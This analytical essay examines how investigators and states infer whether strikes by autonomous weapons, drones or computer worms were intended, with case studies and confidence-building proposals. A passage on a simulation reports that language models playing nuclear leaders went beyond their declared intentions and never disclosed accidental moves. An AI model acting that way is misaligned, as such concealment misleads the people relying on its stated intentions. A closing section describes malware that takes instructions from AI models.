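An enemy can make a weapon miss without touching its software. In August 2026, debris from a Ukrainian drone killed six people and wounded 40 in Arkhipo-Osipovka, a small Russian town on the Black Sea, according to the regional governor (AP, 2026). Investigators cannot tell from debris alone why a drone came down. Russian air defences may have hit it, jamming may have turned it off course, or it may have failed on its own. If defenders shot it down, they changed where it fell, but an attacker who sends drones over towns can expect some to fall there.

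Scharre distinguishes three subtler kinds of interference. An enemy can hack a weapon to change its instructions, feed it false data (which he calls spoofing), or exploit its predictable behaviour. To prove hacking, investigators would need to compare the weapon's software with an untouched copy, which normally only the army that built the weapon has. Spoofing may leave a record of positions that conflicts with the drone's other sensors or with radar tracks. Exploiting the weapon's behaviour may leave no trace in the drone. If someone parked a dummy tank beside a hospital to draw an attack, the drone's log would show an ordinary strike on a tank, and the best evidence of the deception would be the dummy.

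In all three cases, the people who launched the weapon would not be the people who wanted the damage. Proof of who sent the drone would then lead investigators to suspect the wrong people of intending the damage.

A stock market crash shows how long this kind of deception can take to uncover. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes. Regulators concluded that year that an automated sale had started the fall and that other trading programs had made it worse. US prosecutors did not charge a London trader with manipulating the market until April 2015. One regulator said the manipulation was partly responsible for the crash, but researchers still pointed to several causes. Investigators of a drone strike would probably have far less data, much of it in enemy hands.

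### When systems interact

The second Patriot shootdown in Iraq began on 2 April 2003, when a battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. Electromagnetic interference had probably created the false signal, perhaps because the army had set up its radars in an unusual arrangement. Crews had kept their Patriots on standby since the loss of the Tornado. When the false alarm came, the operator switched the system to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. It launched a missile, which hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot.

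Investigators needed more than one record to explain what happened. The radar reported a threat, the operator prepared for it, and the launcher fired as it was set to do. Even with access to the equipment, the crew and the army's own files, investigators could not determine why the missile had homed in on that particular aircraft. It may simply have been nearby when the missile began searching for a target.

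This is the clearest accident of the five types, since nobody could have predicted that sequence. But Scharre argues that some unforeseen failures are inevitable if an army uses complicated weapons for long enough. An army that accepts his argument takes a general risk when it deploys such weapons. The F/A-18 pilot's death is still an accidental effect, because accepting that risk doesn't mean the army foresaw any particular death as likely.

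Groups of autonomous drones could make such failures larger and harder to reconstruct. Bondar thinks V2Us may recognise one another by markings on their wings and adjust their flight when one is lost, though she says nobody can confirm this. If one drone in a group of seven mistook a bus for a military lorry and the others joined its attack, those six might have no record of the original mistake. Investigators would need the module from the first drone, which would probably have blown itself up. The state that launched the group might hold better evidence, but it would have to persuade others that its records were genuine.

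## Can a state show that a strike by its own weapon was unintended?

A government whose drone hits a bus in a neighbouring country will probably say that the drone malfunctioned. It has nearly as much reason to say this if it ordered the strike, because the neighbour is less likely to retaliate against a mistake. The statement alone is therefore almost no evidence that the strike was unintended.

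A government's claim that its drone malfunctioned is weak evidence that a strike was unintended, because most guilty governments would say the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the neighbour starts by thinking an accident and a deliberate strike equally likely. If every innocent government and 95 percent of guilty ones would claim a malfunction, then by Bayes' rule the claim raises the probability of an accident from 50 percent to only 51. Now suppose that half of innocent governments would also hand over the drone's logs, but only 5 percent of guilty ones would. Handing them over raises the probability to 91 percent. Refusing lowers it only to 36 percent, because half of innocent governments would refuse too.

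### What a guilty state would avoid

An act is good evidence of innocence if it would hurt a guilty state much more than an innocent one. Even a large compensation payment is weak evidence, because the amount is the same whether or not the strike was deliberate, and a state that wanted the bus destroyed may even consider the money worth paying.

| Act | Extra cost to a guilty state | What an adversary learns |
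|---|---|---|
| Paying compensation | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Punishing officers | Some, since they may reveal their orders | Who was in charge |
| Grounding the weapon | Moderate | Which weapon is out of use, and for how long |
| Giving the victim the logs | High, if they record the real target | How the weapon navigates, recognises targets and fails |
| Accepting a joint inquiry | Highest, because the victim can ask its own questions | The same, plus command arrangements and safety procedures |

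Dismissing the officers involved is weak evidence that a strike was unintended. Officers who had followed orders might say so in public, but a guilty government can dismiss people who know nothing about the order, or quietly look after those it dismisses. Grounding the weapon is somewhat better evidence, because a guilty state gives up a weapon that works, while an innocent state wants to stop using a faulty one that may hit its own troops next. The guilty state may have other weapons, though, and outsiders can't easily check that the grounded ones stay grounded.

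Logs and joint inquiries are the most convincing evidence a state can offer, but also the most dangerous to share because they can reveal how the weapon works. Suppose the drone mistook the bus for a military lorry. The log would help to prove the accident, but it would also show which features the software uses to recognise lorries, and the neighbour's army could then disguise its own. A state at war might reasonably prefer to remain under suspicion rather than share that information.

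The neighbour also has to trust the logs, which it can check against the wreckage and its own radar tracks. A government could make later forgery harder by depositing a digital fingerprint of each log with a neutral party as soon as the log arrives from the drone. That would not work for a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which sent nothing.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India fired a BrahMos cruise missile that came down about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area. There were no reports of casualties, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The case is a useful test because India admitted the missile was its own, although a BrahMos is not an autonomous weapon. The stakes were high because the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead.

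India's defence ministry called the launch "deeply regrettable" and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to Scroll.in's *Islamabad rejects India's action on accidental firing of BrahMos missile into Pakistan*. Pakistan said the incident could have led to war and demanded a joint investigation. India refused and set up its own court of inquiry, according to The Express Tribune's *India fires three officers over missile fiasco*. In August it dismissed three air force officers, saying they had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures.

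The official explanation had therefore moved from a technical fault to human error. This change gave Pakistan a reason to distrust whatever India said next. It is not evidence of a deliberate launch, because first explanations are often wrong, and a technical fault and a breach of procedure can both contribute to one accident. When India announced the dismissals, it had still not disclosed which variant of the missile was involved, according to the defence publisher Janes.

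The day after the dismissals, Pakistan rejected India's "purported closure" of the matter and again demanded a joint inquiry, according to Dawn's *FO rejects India's 'purported closure' of inquiry into missile accidentally fired* (2022). Pakistan called the findings and punishments "totally unsatisfactory, deficient and inadequate". It also complained that India had evaded its questions about command and control, safety protocols and why India had taken so long to admit the launch.

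Pakistan seems to have treated India's missile launch as an accident, or at least not to have acted on any other belief, though it rejected India's account of how it happened. It asked about safety protocols, which a government that believed India had attacked it on purpose would have had little reason to do. Its question about command and control is also consistent with a suspicion that someone had fired the missile without authority.

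The circumstances probably did more than India's statements to support its claim that the launch was unintended. India fired one missile, which hit nothing of value, and took no further military action. It could conceivably have been testing Pakistan's air defences, but doing so with a nuclear-capable missile would have been very risky. The dismissals can't explain why Pakistan held back in March, because they came five months later.

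India's refusal of a joint inquiry is weak evidence that the strike was intended. The inquiry would have shown India's main rival how India stores, maintains and controls a nuclear-capable missile, so many governments would have refused even after an accident.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai and killed all 290 people on board. The United States said the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Everyone accepted that the crew meant to destroy the aircraft, but they disagreed about whether the United States had meant to harm civilians, or had cared enough to avoid it.

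The US Navy came fairly close to opening its logs when it published a censored version of its investigation that August. The investigation found from the ship's recordings that the airliner had been climbing normally, although crew members had reported it descending towards them. This supports the claim of a mistake, because it suggests that the captain acted on false information. Iran could also check the finding about the airliner's climb against its own air traffic records. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents, partly blames the way officials and contractors had developed the ship's software, which it says set the users up to fail. That explanation is also consistent with an accident, but it makes more people responsible.

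Iran did not accept the American account and took the United States to the International Court of Justice in May 1989. In its pleadings, Iran described American actions up to and including the shooting as "part of a deliberate policy" to help Iraq and provoke Iran, and said the airliner was lost partly as a result. This could mean either that the captain knew he was firing at an airliner, or that the United States had sent warships to confront Iran beside a civilian air route and accepted the danger to passengers. According to The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, some analysts made a version of the second criticism, blaming the captain for reckless behaviour after he entered Iranian waters.

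The navy punished nobody and later gave the captain a medal for his time in command. An innocent state might respond this way because it thinks the crew behaved reasonably in combat, but to the victim the response looks like approval.

The two governments settled in 1996. The United States expressed "deep regret" but did not formally apologise. It paid $61.8 million, or about $213,000 for each person killed, *ex gratia*, that is, without admitting legal liability. Neither side had to prove what the crew or their government had intended, so the settlement is not evidence that Iran had come to believe the American account.

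The United States disclosed more about its accident than India did, yet Iran's accusation was much graver than Pakistan's. The most likely reasons are that the American accident killed 290 people, while the Indian one damaged a wall, and that American and Iranian forces were already fighting each other in the Gulf. Two cases are too few to separate the influence of these factors from that of the quality of the evidence.

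### How people judge accidents

*Inferring Intentions from Consequences* (Chu, Holmes and Traven, 2020) tested whether people are more likely to call an effect of a military operation intentional if it is bad. Some participants read about an American officer in Iraq who orders the destruction of an insurgent weapons facility. In one version, the officer knows that the operation will also kill civilians held by the insurgents, and says, "I don't care." In another, the officer knows that it will save them and is equally indifferent. Other participants read about a heritage site that the operation would destroy or protect.

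*Inferring Intentions from Consequences* reports in its appendix that 79 percent of people who read about a harmful effect thought the officer had caused it intentionally, compared with 36 percent of those who read about a helpful effect. These figures come from the main online sample of 783 people, and a university sample of 328 gave a similar result. People who judged the order more immoral were also more likely to call its effect intentional.

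The harm in this story was an accepted effect, yet most people called it intentional. A government that says "we were not aiming at the bus" may therefore persuade few people if it seems to have known the bus was likely to be there. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge a harm that nobody foresaw.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, studied a case closer to that of a faulty weapon. They asked American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. Blaming a machine may therefore be a worse excuse than blaming a soldier's mistake, perhaps because the experts held the rival responsible for choosing to use such a weapon. But the experts were told that the deaths were accidental,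 so the experiment measured how much they wanted to punish an accident, not whether they would have believed that it was one.

Automation may make a state's claim that a strike was an accident more believable, even if it makes the accident harder to forgive. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which members of the public considered Russian nuclear threats against NATO. In scenarios where Russia had automated its nuclear launch system, the share who expected it to use nuclear weapons by mistake was more than 13 percentage points higher. The experiment covered possible future mistakes, though, and people may be less willing to believe a strike was an accident once it has killed someone.

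In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) studied the side whose weapon misfired. They put 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised an American president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second round, the president had used it regardless of their advice, and it had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams then chose a response to China's reaction, and their choices were affected by whether China wanted to escalate. But describing the weapon as inaccurate, or its crew as poorly trained, had made no measurable difference to their first-round recommendations. With only 48 teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. If real governments are as insensitive to such warnings, a victim will find it easier to argue that they accepted the risk.

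*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On 46 turns across 21 games, the software replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the change. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their rivals, but none said that a move had been unintended, and the rivals read the accidents as aggression. Two of the accidents turned lesser nuclear moves by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

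The rivals had some reason for suspicion, since the models also deliberately went beyond their declared intentions. No model claimed an accident, so Payne could not observe whether a rival would have believed such a claim. It is also unclear how far language models in a game behave like governments.

None of these experiments tested the question directly. To test it, researchers could describe the same drone strike to every participant but vary what the responsible state does next. Some participants would read only a denial, while others would read that the state opened its logs or dismissed officers. Each participant would then rate how likely it was that the state had ordered the strike.

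### Agreements on incidents

Specialists disagree about how often accidents lead to war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. Szarejko and Arquilla (2021), in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age*, cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that a false warning of a French invasion started the Seven Years' War in the 18th century. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an accident, because Szarejko and Arquilla include unauthorised attacks.

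Szarejko and Arquilla propose a cyber version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement required ships to use accepted signals when they manoeuvred close together, and to tell surface vessels when submarines were exercising nearby. The two sides reported accidents through naval attachés in each other's capitals and met every year to review the agreement. In the cyber version, states would agree which systems were off limits, such as those that control nuclear weapons, and would quietly tell each other about accidents through similar attachés. Szarejko and Arquilla would start with two countries and include private companies in some way, because those companies have so much at stake in cyberspace.

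They raise the main objection themselves, which is that the state responsible for a cyber accident would have to admit the operation and say its effects were unintended, and the victim might not believe it even if it was telling the truth. At sea, it was generally clear who was involved and who was at fault.

Having to admit that the weapon was its own may be an even greater obstacle for a state than not being believed. Russia denies releasing NotPetya, and neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged Stuxnet, so none of them could have used such a channel to explain that a worm had spread too far. Szarejko and Arquilla hope that better digital forensics will help by exposing anonymous attackers, but identifying an attacker would not show what the attacker intended.

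In a 2021 report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the agreement as a forum where states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

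The existing rules leave a gap for uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

If states told each other in advance how their drones behave near a border, they could more easily notice when one did something unusual. They would still have to work out whether it was malfunctioning or following secret orders. An agreement would be more useful if its members also committed beforehand to open their logs after an accident. In the earlier example, half of innocent governments refused to do this, so a refusal was weak evidence of guilt. If 90 percent of innocent governments complied under an agreement, and guilty governments behaved as before, a refusal would lower the probability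 that the strike was an accident to about 10 percent, instead of 36. Rivals would be hard to persuade to sign, because each would be agreeing to reveal its weapons' faults to the other.

Work on these agreements is at an early stage. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study such agreements for autonomous systems. After a workshop funded by the grant, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The agreements may also fail when states most need them. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises, measures of this kind appeared ineffective in a full-blown crisis.

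### Deliberate "accidents"

If states routinely accept malfunctions as an excuse, some may attack on purpose and then report an accident. This is easier with an autonomous weapon than with a missile fired by a crew, because no officer has to lie about firing the weapon.

A government can also take advantage of an act it did not order. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931, one of the cases that Szarejko and Arquilla take from Sagan, was organised by army officers against the wishes of the civilian government. Japan then kept the territory, whereas giving it back would have been strong evidence that the government had not wanted the invasion. A state whose drone has destroyed a radar station has nothing to give back, so the victim cannot judge the state's intent in this way.

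Some states may not want their weapons to look reliable. *Out of the Loop Again* notes that a country making nuclear threats could gain from fears of an accident, because its opponent might back down sooner. Such a state would have little reason to prove that its systems were under control.

The claim that a strike was unintended becomes less believable when a state repeats it, but that gives little protection against a state that needs only one strike, for example on a radar that guards the route for a larger attack.

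An agreement could discourage states from passing off deliberate strikes as accidents by making every accident expensive, but if accidents were too expensive, honest governments would stop admitting to them. A fixed payment, owed whether or not the strike was intended, would at least compensate victims without an argument about intent. It would deter a deliberate strike only if it exceeded the target's value to the attacker. At the rate the United States paid in 1996, killing 100 people would cost about $21 million, which is less than the price of a modern fighter aircraft.

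## Where does the comparison between worms and autonomous weapons fail?

People who study autonomous machines already use worms as a precedent. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO workshop, cites Stuxnet as a "perfect example" of code built for one target that got out and had unintended effects. Applied to intent, the comparison is an argument in three steps:

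1. A worm and an autonomous weapon both act after release without further orders.
2. Both meet conditions that their makers did not foresee.
3. Investigators should therefore read evidence of intent in the same way for both.

Worms and autonomous weapons both act more or less without further orders, but the weapons require people to make decisions more often. Someone can release a worm once and leave it running for years, while an army launches each drone separately. Scharre points out that a crew can stop launching Harpies when one goes wrong, though it may be unable to recall those already in the air. Each new launch is evidence of what the operators were willing to accept.

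Almost all weapons can encounter unforeseen conditions. Even an artillery shell can land beside a bus that nobody expected. How much the operators could have found out beforehand matters more. NotPetya's operators would have had to know how Maersk connected its offices to predict the damage there, whereas a drone crew can look at a map of the area.

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were completely true. How strongly a clue suggests that operators accepted a harm, rather than caused it by accident, depends on what they could know and prevent. If a drone's operators could have known more than a worm's, the same missing safeguard is stronger evidence that they accepted the harm.

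An autonomous weapon's makers and users are also more likely than a worm's to be different people. WannaCry's makers probably released it themselves, whereas a drone crew may never meet the engineers who wrote the drone's targeting software. According to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, operators could in some cases "justifiably claim" that they did not intend an unexpected strike. Even if they were telling the truth, investigators would still need to ask what the engineers and commanders knew.

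### Copies, range and harm

Unlike a worm, a robotic weapon such as a drone cannot copy itself. It has limited fuel and can do damage only where it is physically present. In *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems-but Not Cyber-Weapons?*, the law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016) compared cyber weapons with autonomous weapons feature by feature, when he still regarded the latter as hypothetical. He thought cyber weapons could do far more harm because they can copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control.

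A drone's limited range makes its operators' intent easier to infer than a worm author's. The Molniya has a declared range of 40 kilometres, so its intended target was probably within a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres around the launch site. The time of launch is further evidence of intent, because a crew that sends a drone over a market town on a weekday morning can expect crowds. The operators also have less excuse for not foreseeing the harm, since they could have checked what was in the area.

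The advantage shrinks as weapons fly further. Scharre describes a hypothetical radar-hunting drone that stays in the air for 8 to 24 hours, roams for thousands of miles and fires several missiles. Investigators would learn little from knowing where it took off.

Infection is often harmless or reversible, and death is not. Most of the computers Stuxnet infected needed only a clean-up, so its operators could accept tens of thousands of infections without accepting serious harm to anyone. A drone's operators can't separate the two in this way, because a drone normally does its damage when it hits something. People who don't want to kill bystanders also have a stronger reason to take precautions than people who merely don't want to infect their computers. A missing precaution is therefore stronger evidence of acceptance when the weapon is a drone. (The contrast is weaker for wipers, since NotPetya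 disrupted hospitals.)

### What investigators have left to study

Every computer that a worm infects holds a copy until someone removes it. Symantec collected thousands of samples of Stuxnet, many from computers that the payload had not damaged. Those computers were useful evidence of what the attackers had not wanted to damage.

A drone may also ignore many objects before it attacks one. Suppose it correctly ignores forty tractors and then mistakes the forty-first for a tank. Unless its log survives, investigators will know only about the last tractor, and they may wrongly suspect that someone told the drone to attack farm machinery. The explosion may also destroy the only copy of the software that made the choice. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were fortunate to be able to read the object-recognition code (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*).

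Investigators can usually identify who sent a drone more easily than who wrote a worm. Anderson expected this because autonomous weapons operate in the physical world, where they leave wreckage and radar tracks. An investigator may therefore learn quickly who sent the drone, but may have less evidence than a malware analyst about what the sender wanted.

### Written rules and trained classifiers

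An analyst can read Stuxnet's written target checks and work out, without running the code, whether it would attack a given plant.

A drone that recognises targets in camera images usually relies on a classifier, software that learns from example pictures to sort objects into classes. It gives each object a score for each class, and a simple weapon might attack a suspected tank when

score(tank, image) ≥ *t*

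People chose the list of classes and the threshold *t*, and investigators may be able to read both. But they can't read how the software scores a picture, because the score depends on a huge set of numbers that the training process adjusted. They have to test the software to find out how it would score a muddy tractor at dusk.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) describes a much older case of the same problem. In the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but they practised with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. On the battlefield, the dogs sought out the Soviet tanks, which smelled familiar. The trainers clearly wanted the dogs to attack German tanks, but nobody could have inferred that from the tanks the dogs chose.

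Investigators can still learn something about acceptance from a classifier's error rates. Suppose a drone's software recognises 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a district with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would on average label 9 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles as tanks, so more than half of its chosen targets would be wrong. In a desert with 10 tanks and only 20 civilian vehicles, it would mistake an average of 0.2 civilian vehicles for tanks.

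The drone runs the same software in the desert and in the crowded district. An army that knew the error rates and used the drone in the district accepted strikes on civilian vehicles, while a wrong strike in the desert would more plausibly be accidental. Raising the threshold *t* would reduce false alarms but miss more tanks, so the army's choice of *t* is also evidence of what it was prepared to accept. The best evidence would be the army's own test results, which are unlikely to be on board the drone.

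Software that keeps learning after its release would be even harder to interpret. Crootof warns that such a weapon could become significantly different from the one that military lawyers approved. In that case, even a perfect copy recovered from the wreckage would not show what its makers had originally deployed. None of the three worms changed in this way, and Stuxnet changed only when its makers issued a new version.

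### Five hundred identical drones

Scharre points out that identical weapons share their software flaws, which is a good reason not to make too much of the fact that a drone, unlike a worm, has only one body. Thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake, because people are more varied. Militaries therefore have to consider what Scharre calls "aggregate damage potential", the harm that all the weapons of one type could do if they began to fail.

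Shared faults already occur in crewed aircraft. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though the line's location was well known.

Suppose a drone's software mistakes one model of tractor for a tank, and each flight has a 1 percent chance of ending in a strike on such a tractor. The table compares one faulty drone with 500 that share the fault, with each drone flying once.

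| | Chance of at least one wrong strike | Average number of wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty drone | 1% | 0.01 |
| 500 faulty drones, each meeting tractors independently | 99.3% | 5 |
| 500 faulty drones that all fail together if one event occurs | 1% | 5 |

The 99.3 percent is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰. The fault in the last row resembles the one in the F-22s. There is a 99 percent chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1 percent chance that all 500 drones attack the wrong target.

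If an army knows about the tractor fault and launches one drone, a wrong strike is unlikely and would be accidental. If it launches all 500, it can be almost certain of hitting some tractors, so it has accepted those strikes even if it can't predict which tractors will be hit. A simultaneous failure of the whole fleet would be far worse but would still count as accidental, because the army thought it unlikely, though a court might call the army reckless for taking the risk.

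Scharre's argument supports part of the comparison with worms, since a fleet can repeat one mistake in many places before anyone understands it. A fleet also gives investigators more copies of the software to study. If one drone explodes, they may find the same software in another that failed to explode, although they would have to show that both ran the same version.

Unlike a worm, a fleet of drones does not copy itself. Five hundred single-use drones can make at most 500 wrong strikes, whereas the number of copies of a worm released does not limit how many computers it can infect. The army can also stop launching drones partway, while operators of a worm they cannot recall have no comparable chance to stop. If one strike in 100 is wrong and the army launches ten drones a day, the first wrong strike would come after about ten days on average, with about 400 drones left. If the army then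 launched the rest without fixing the fault, it should expect about four more wrong strikes, and it would be knowingly accepting them.

### Was Stuxnet an autonomous weapon?

If Stuxnet was itself an autonomous weapon, as some lawyers have suggested, it would be an early example of one rather than an analogy.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) classifies all three worms as autonomous cyber weapons, which it defines as state-authorised systems that select their actions, and their targets from a set, without a person approving each attack. It excludes the SolarWinds operation because people directed it. The paper also scores how well the operators could predict each worm's targets, where 1 means that they could have listed every target in advance. Stuxnet gets 0.55, NotPetya 0.15 and WannaCry 0.10. The paper calls these scores illustrative,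 but their order is plausible.

Crootof's categories make Stuxnet harder to classify. She distinguishes autonomous weapons from automated ones, such as a simple landmine, which respond predictably to a preset trigger and do not select a target. She quotes Scharre's view that Stuxnet had "a tremendous amount of autonomy" within limits set by its safety features. Yet its payload worked much like an automated weapon, because people had chosen the centrifuges at Natanz as the target and the code activated only when it detected them.

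The disagreement is partly about the word "target". Stuxnet's operators chose the plant, and the worm found the individual controllers. The word fits NotPetya less well. NotPetya selected which computers to infect, but its payload then destroyed data on practically any computer where it ran.

Nayak and colleagues note that the label "autonomous weapon" does not change which state is responsible. It also does little to help investigators infer intent. Even if Stuxnet was an autonomous weapon, it had exceptionally precise written conditions. The analysts' success in identifying its target is therefore a poor guide to how much they would learn from a drone with a trained classifier.

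### Sea mines as a rival precedent

Sea mines resemble autonomous weapons in some of the respects in which worms do not.

| | Worm | Sea mine | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | Yes | No | No |
| Searches for targets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Basis for attacking | Written rules | A trigger, such as contact with a hull | Written rules or a trained classifier |
| Time in operation | Up to years | Up to years | Usually minutes or hours |
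| Main harm | Lost data and disruption | Death and sunken ships | Death and destruction |

A naval mine is a single physical object that kills, and where a navy laid it is good evidence of the risks the navy accepted. Even so, proving who laid a mine may not prove what they intended, as the court's reasoning about the mine in *Oil Platforms* suggests. The difficulty of proving intent therefore predates computer code and does not depend on a weapon that copies itself.

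The law on naval mines also avoids the question of intent. A 1907 treaty bans anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose, and drifting ones that stay live for more than an hour after the crew loses control of them. The treaty in effect requires a kill switch, and a navy that leaves it out breaks the rule whatever it wanted the mines to hit. States could adopt a similar rule for drones, for example by requiring them to disarm after a set time.

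Anderson thinks mines are a poor comparison because they only react and nobody can aim them at a particular target, whereas an autonomous weapon searches for one. Crootof similarly thinks that treating autonomous weapons as "smarter sea mines", or as more independent versions of other familiar weapons, understates their capacity for independent action. But the difference can disappear when something goes wrong. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, with the point that autonomous weapons that stop obeying commands could amount to "accidental mining" over a wide area.

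Mines are a better precedent than worms for judging what risks an army accepted when it put a weapon where it did, but a worm is more useful for learning what someone wanted to hit, because a mine with a simple contact trigger contains almost no information about that.

### Borrowed categories and separate debates

Crootof is mainly concerned that an analogy can settle a legal question before anyone has argued about it. If an autonomous weapon is like other weapons, it is lawful as long as someone can use it in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. If it is like a soldier, it has to make that distinction itself, and in 2018 she thought no such weapon could. She finds that supporters and opponents of a ban both switch between these analogies when it suits them. She also rejects comparisons to child soldiers and animals.

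She adds that analogies limit what people imagine. Someone who thinks of a "driverless car" pictures a conventional car, although an autonomous vehicle need not have a steering wheel. She concludes that autonomous weapons need new law. She has argued elsewhere that states should be strictly liable for the harm these weapons cause, which would let victims claim compensation without proving intent.

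Her objection is strongest against lawyers who apply a whole body of rules because of one resemblance. Investigators can borrow more selectively, for example by looking for target checks, as Stuxnet's analysts did, without expecting thousands of samples. But her point about imagination applies to them too, because an investigator trained on worms may look for the answer in the code and neglect the army's test results and its decisions to keep launching.

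Anderson asked why states were in such a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons when cyber weapons already existed and were spreading. His answers, which he calls speculative, are mostly about self-interest. Many states could build cyber weapons and might want to keep them, whereas only a few could build advanced autonomous weapons. The other states therefore had reason to restrain those few, especially the United States.

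Diplomats, however, took up cyber weapons before autonomous weapons. Vignard notes in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* that Russia sponsored the first UN resolution on information security in 1998, while informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014. The cyber talks took place in closed groups of 15 to 25 states, and campaigners showed little interest in them. The talks on autonomous weapons were more open, and campaigners helped to put the issue high on the international agenda. A simpler explanation than Anderson's may be that people find it easier to picture a machine killing someone than a worm wiping a server.

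Later events only partly support him. He expected autonomous weapons to require a strong military industry, but the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars. If states wanted rules mainly because they couldn't build the weapons, support for rules should have weakened as the parts became cheap. Yet many countries still wanted binding rules in 2026. The opponents did include military powers such as the United States and Russia, as his theory would predict.

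The two debates are separate, but this is not evidence that the weapons differ in kind. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber systems, but Vignard reports that its drafters had practical reasons for this. Cyber operations raised special issues that would have delayed a policy they needed urgently.

### Malware that consults an AI model

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers described malware that gets instructions from an AI model as it runs, and attackers who leave much of an intrusion to an AI system. Such malware is less different from weapons that use trained classifiers than malware that follows written rules. If a model selects which computers to damage, an analyst can't determine its targets by reading exact conditions in the code, as analysts did with Stuxnet, and has to test the model much as a drone investigator tests a classifier.

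But attackers usually give such a model its instructions in ordinary language, which may state their purpose more plainly than code would. An instruction to damage only one company's computers would be strong evidence of the intended effect, unless someone had planted it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider may also have a record of each request and could block the attackers' access. Investigators wouldn't have that record if the malware carried its own model, but they could still collect copies of the malware from infected computers.
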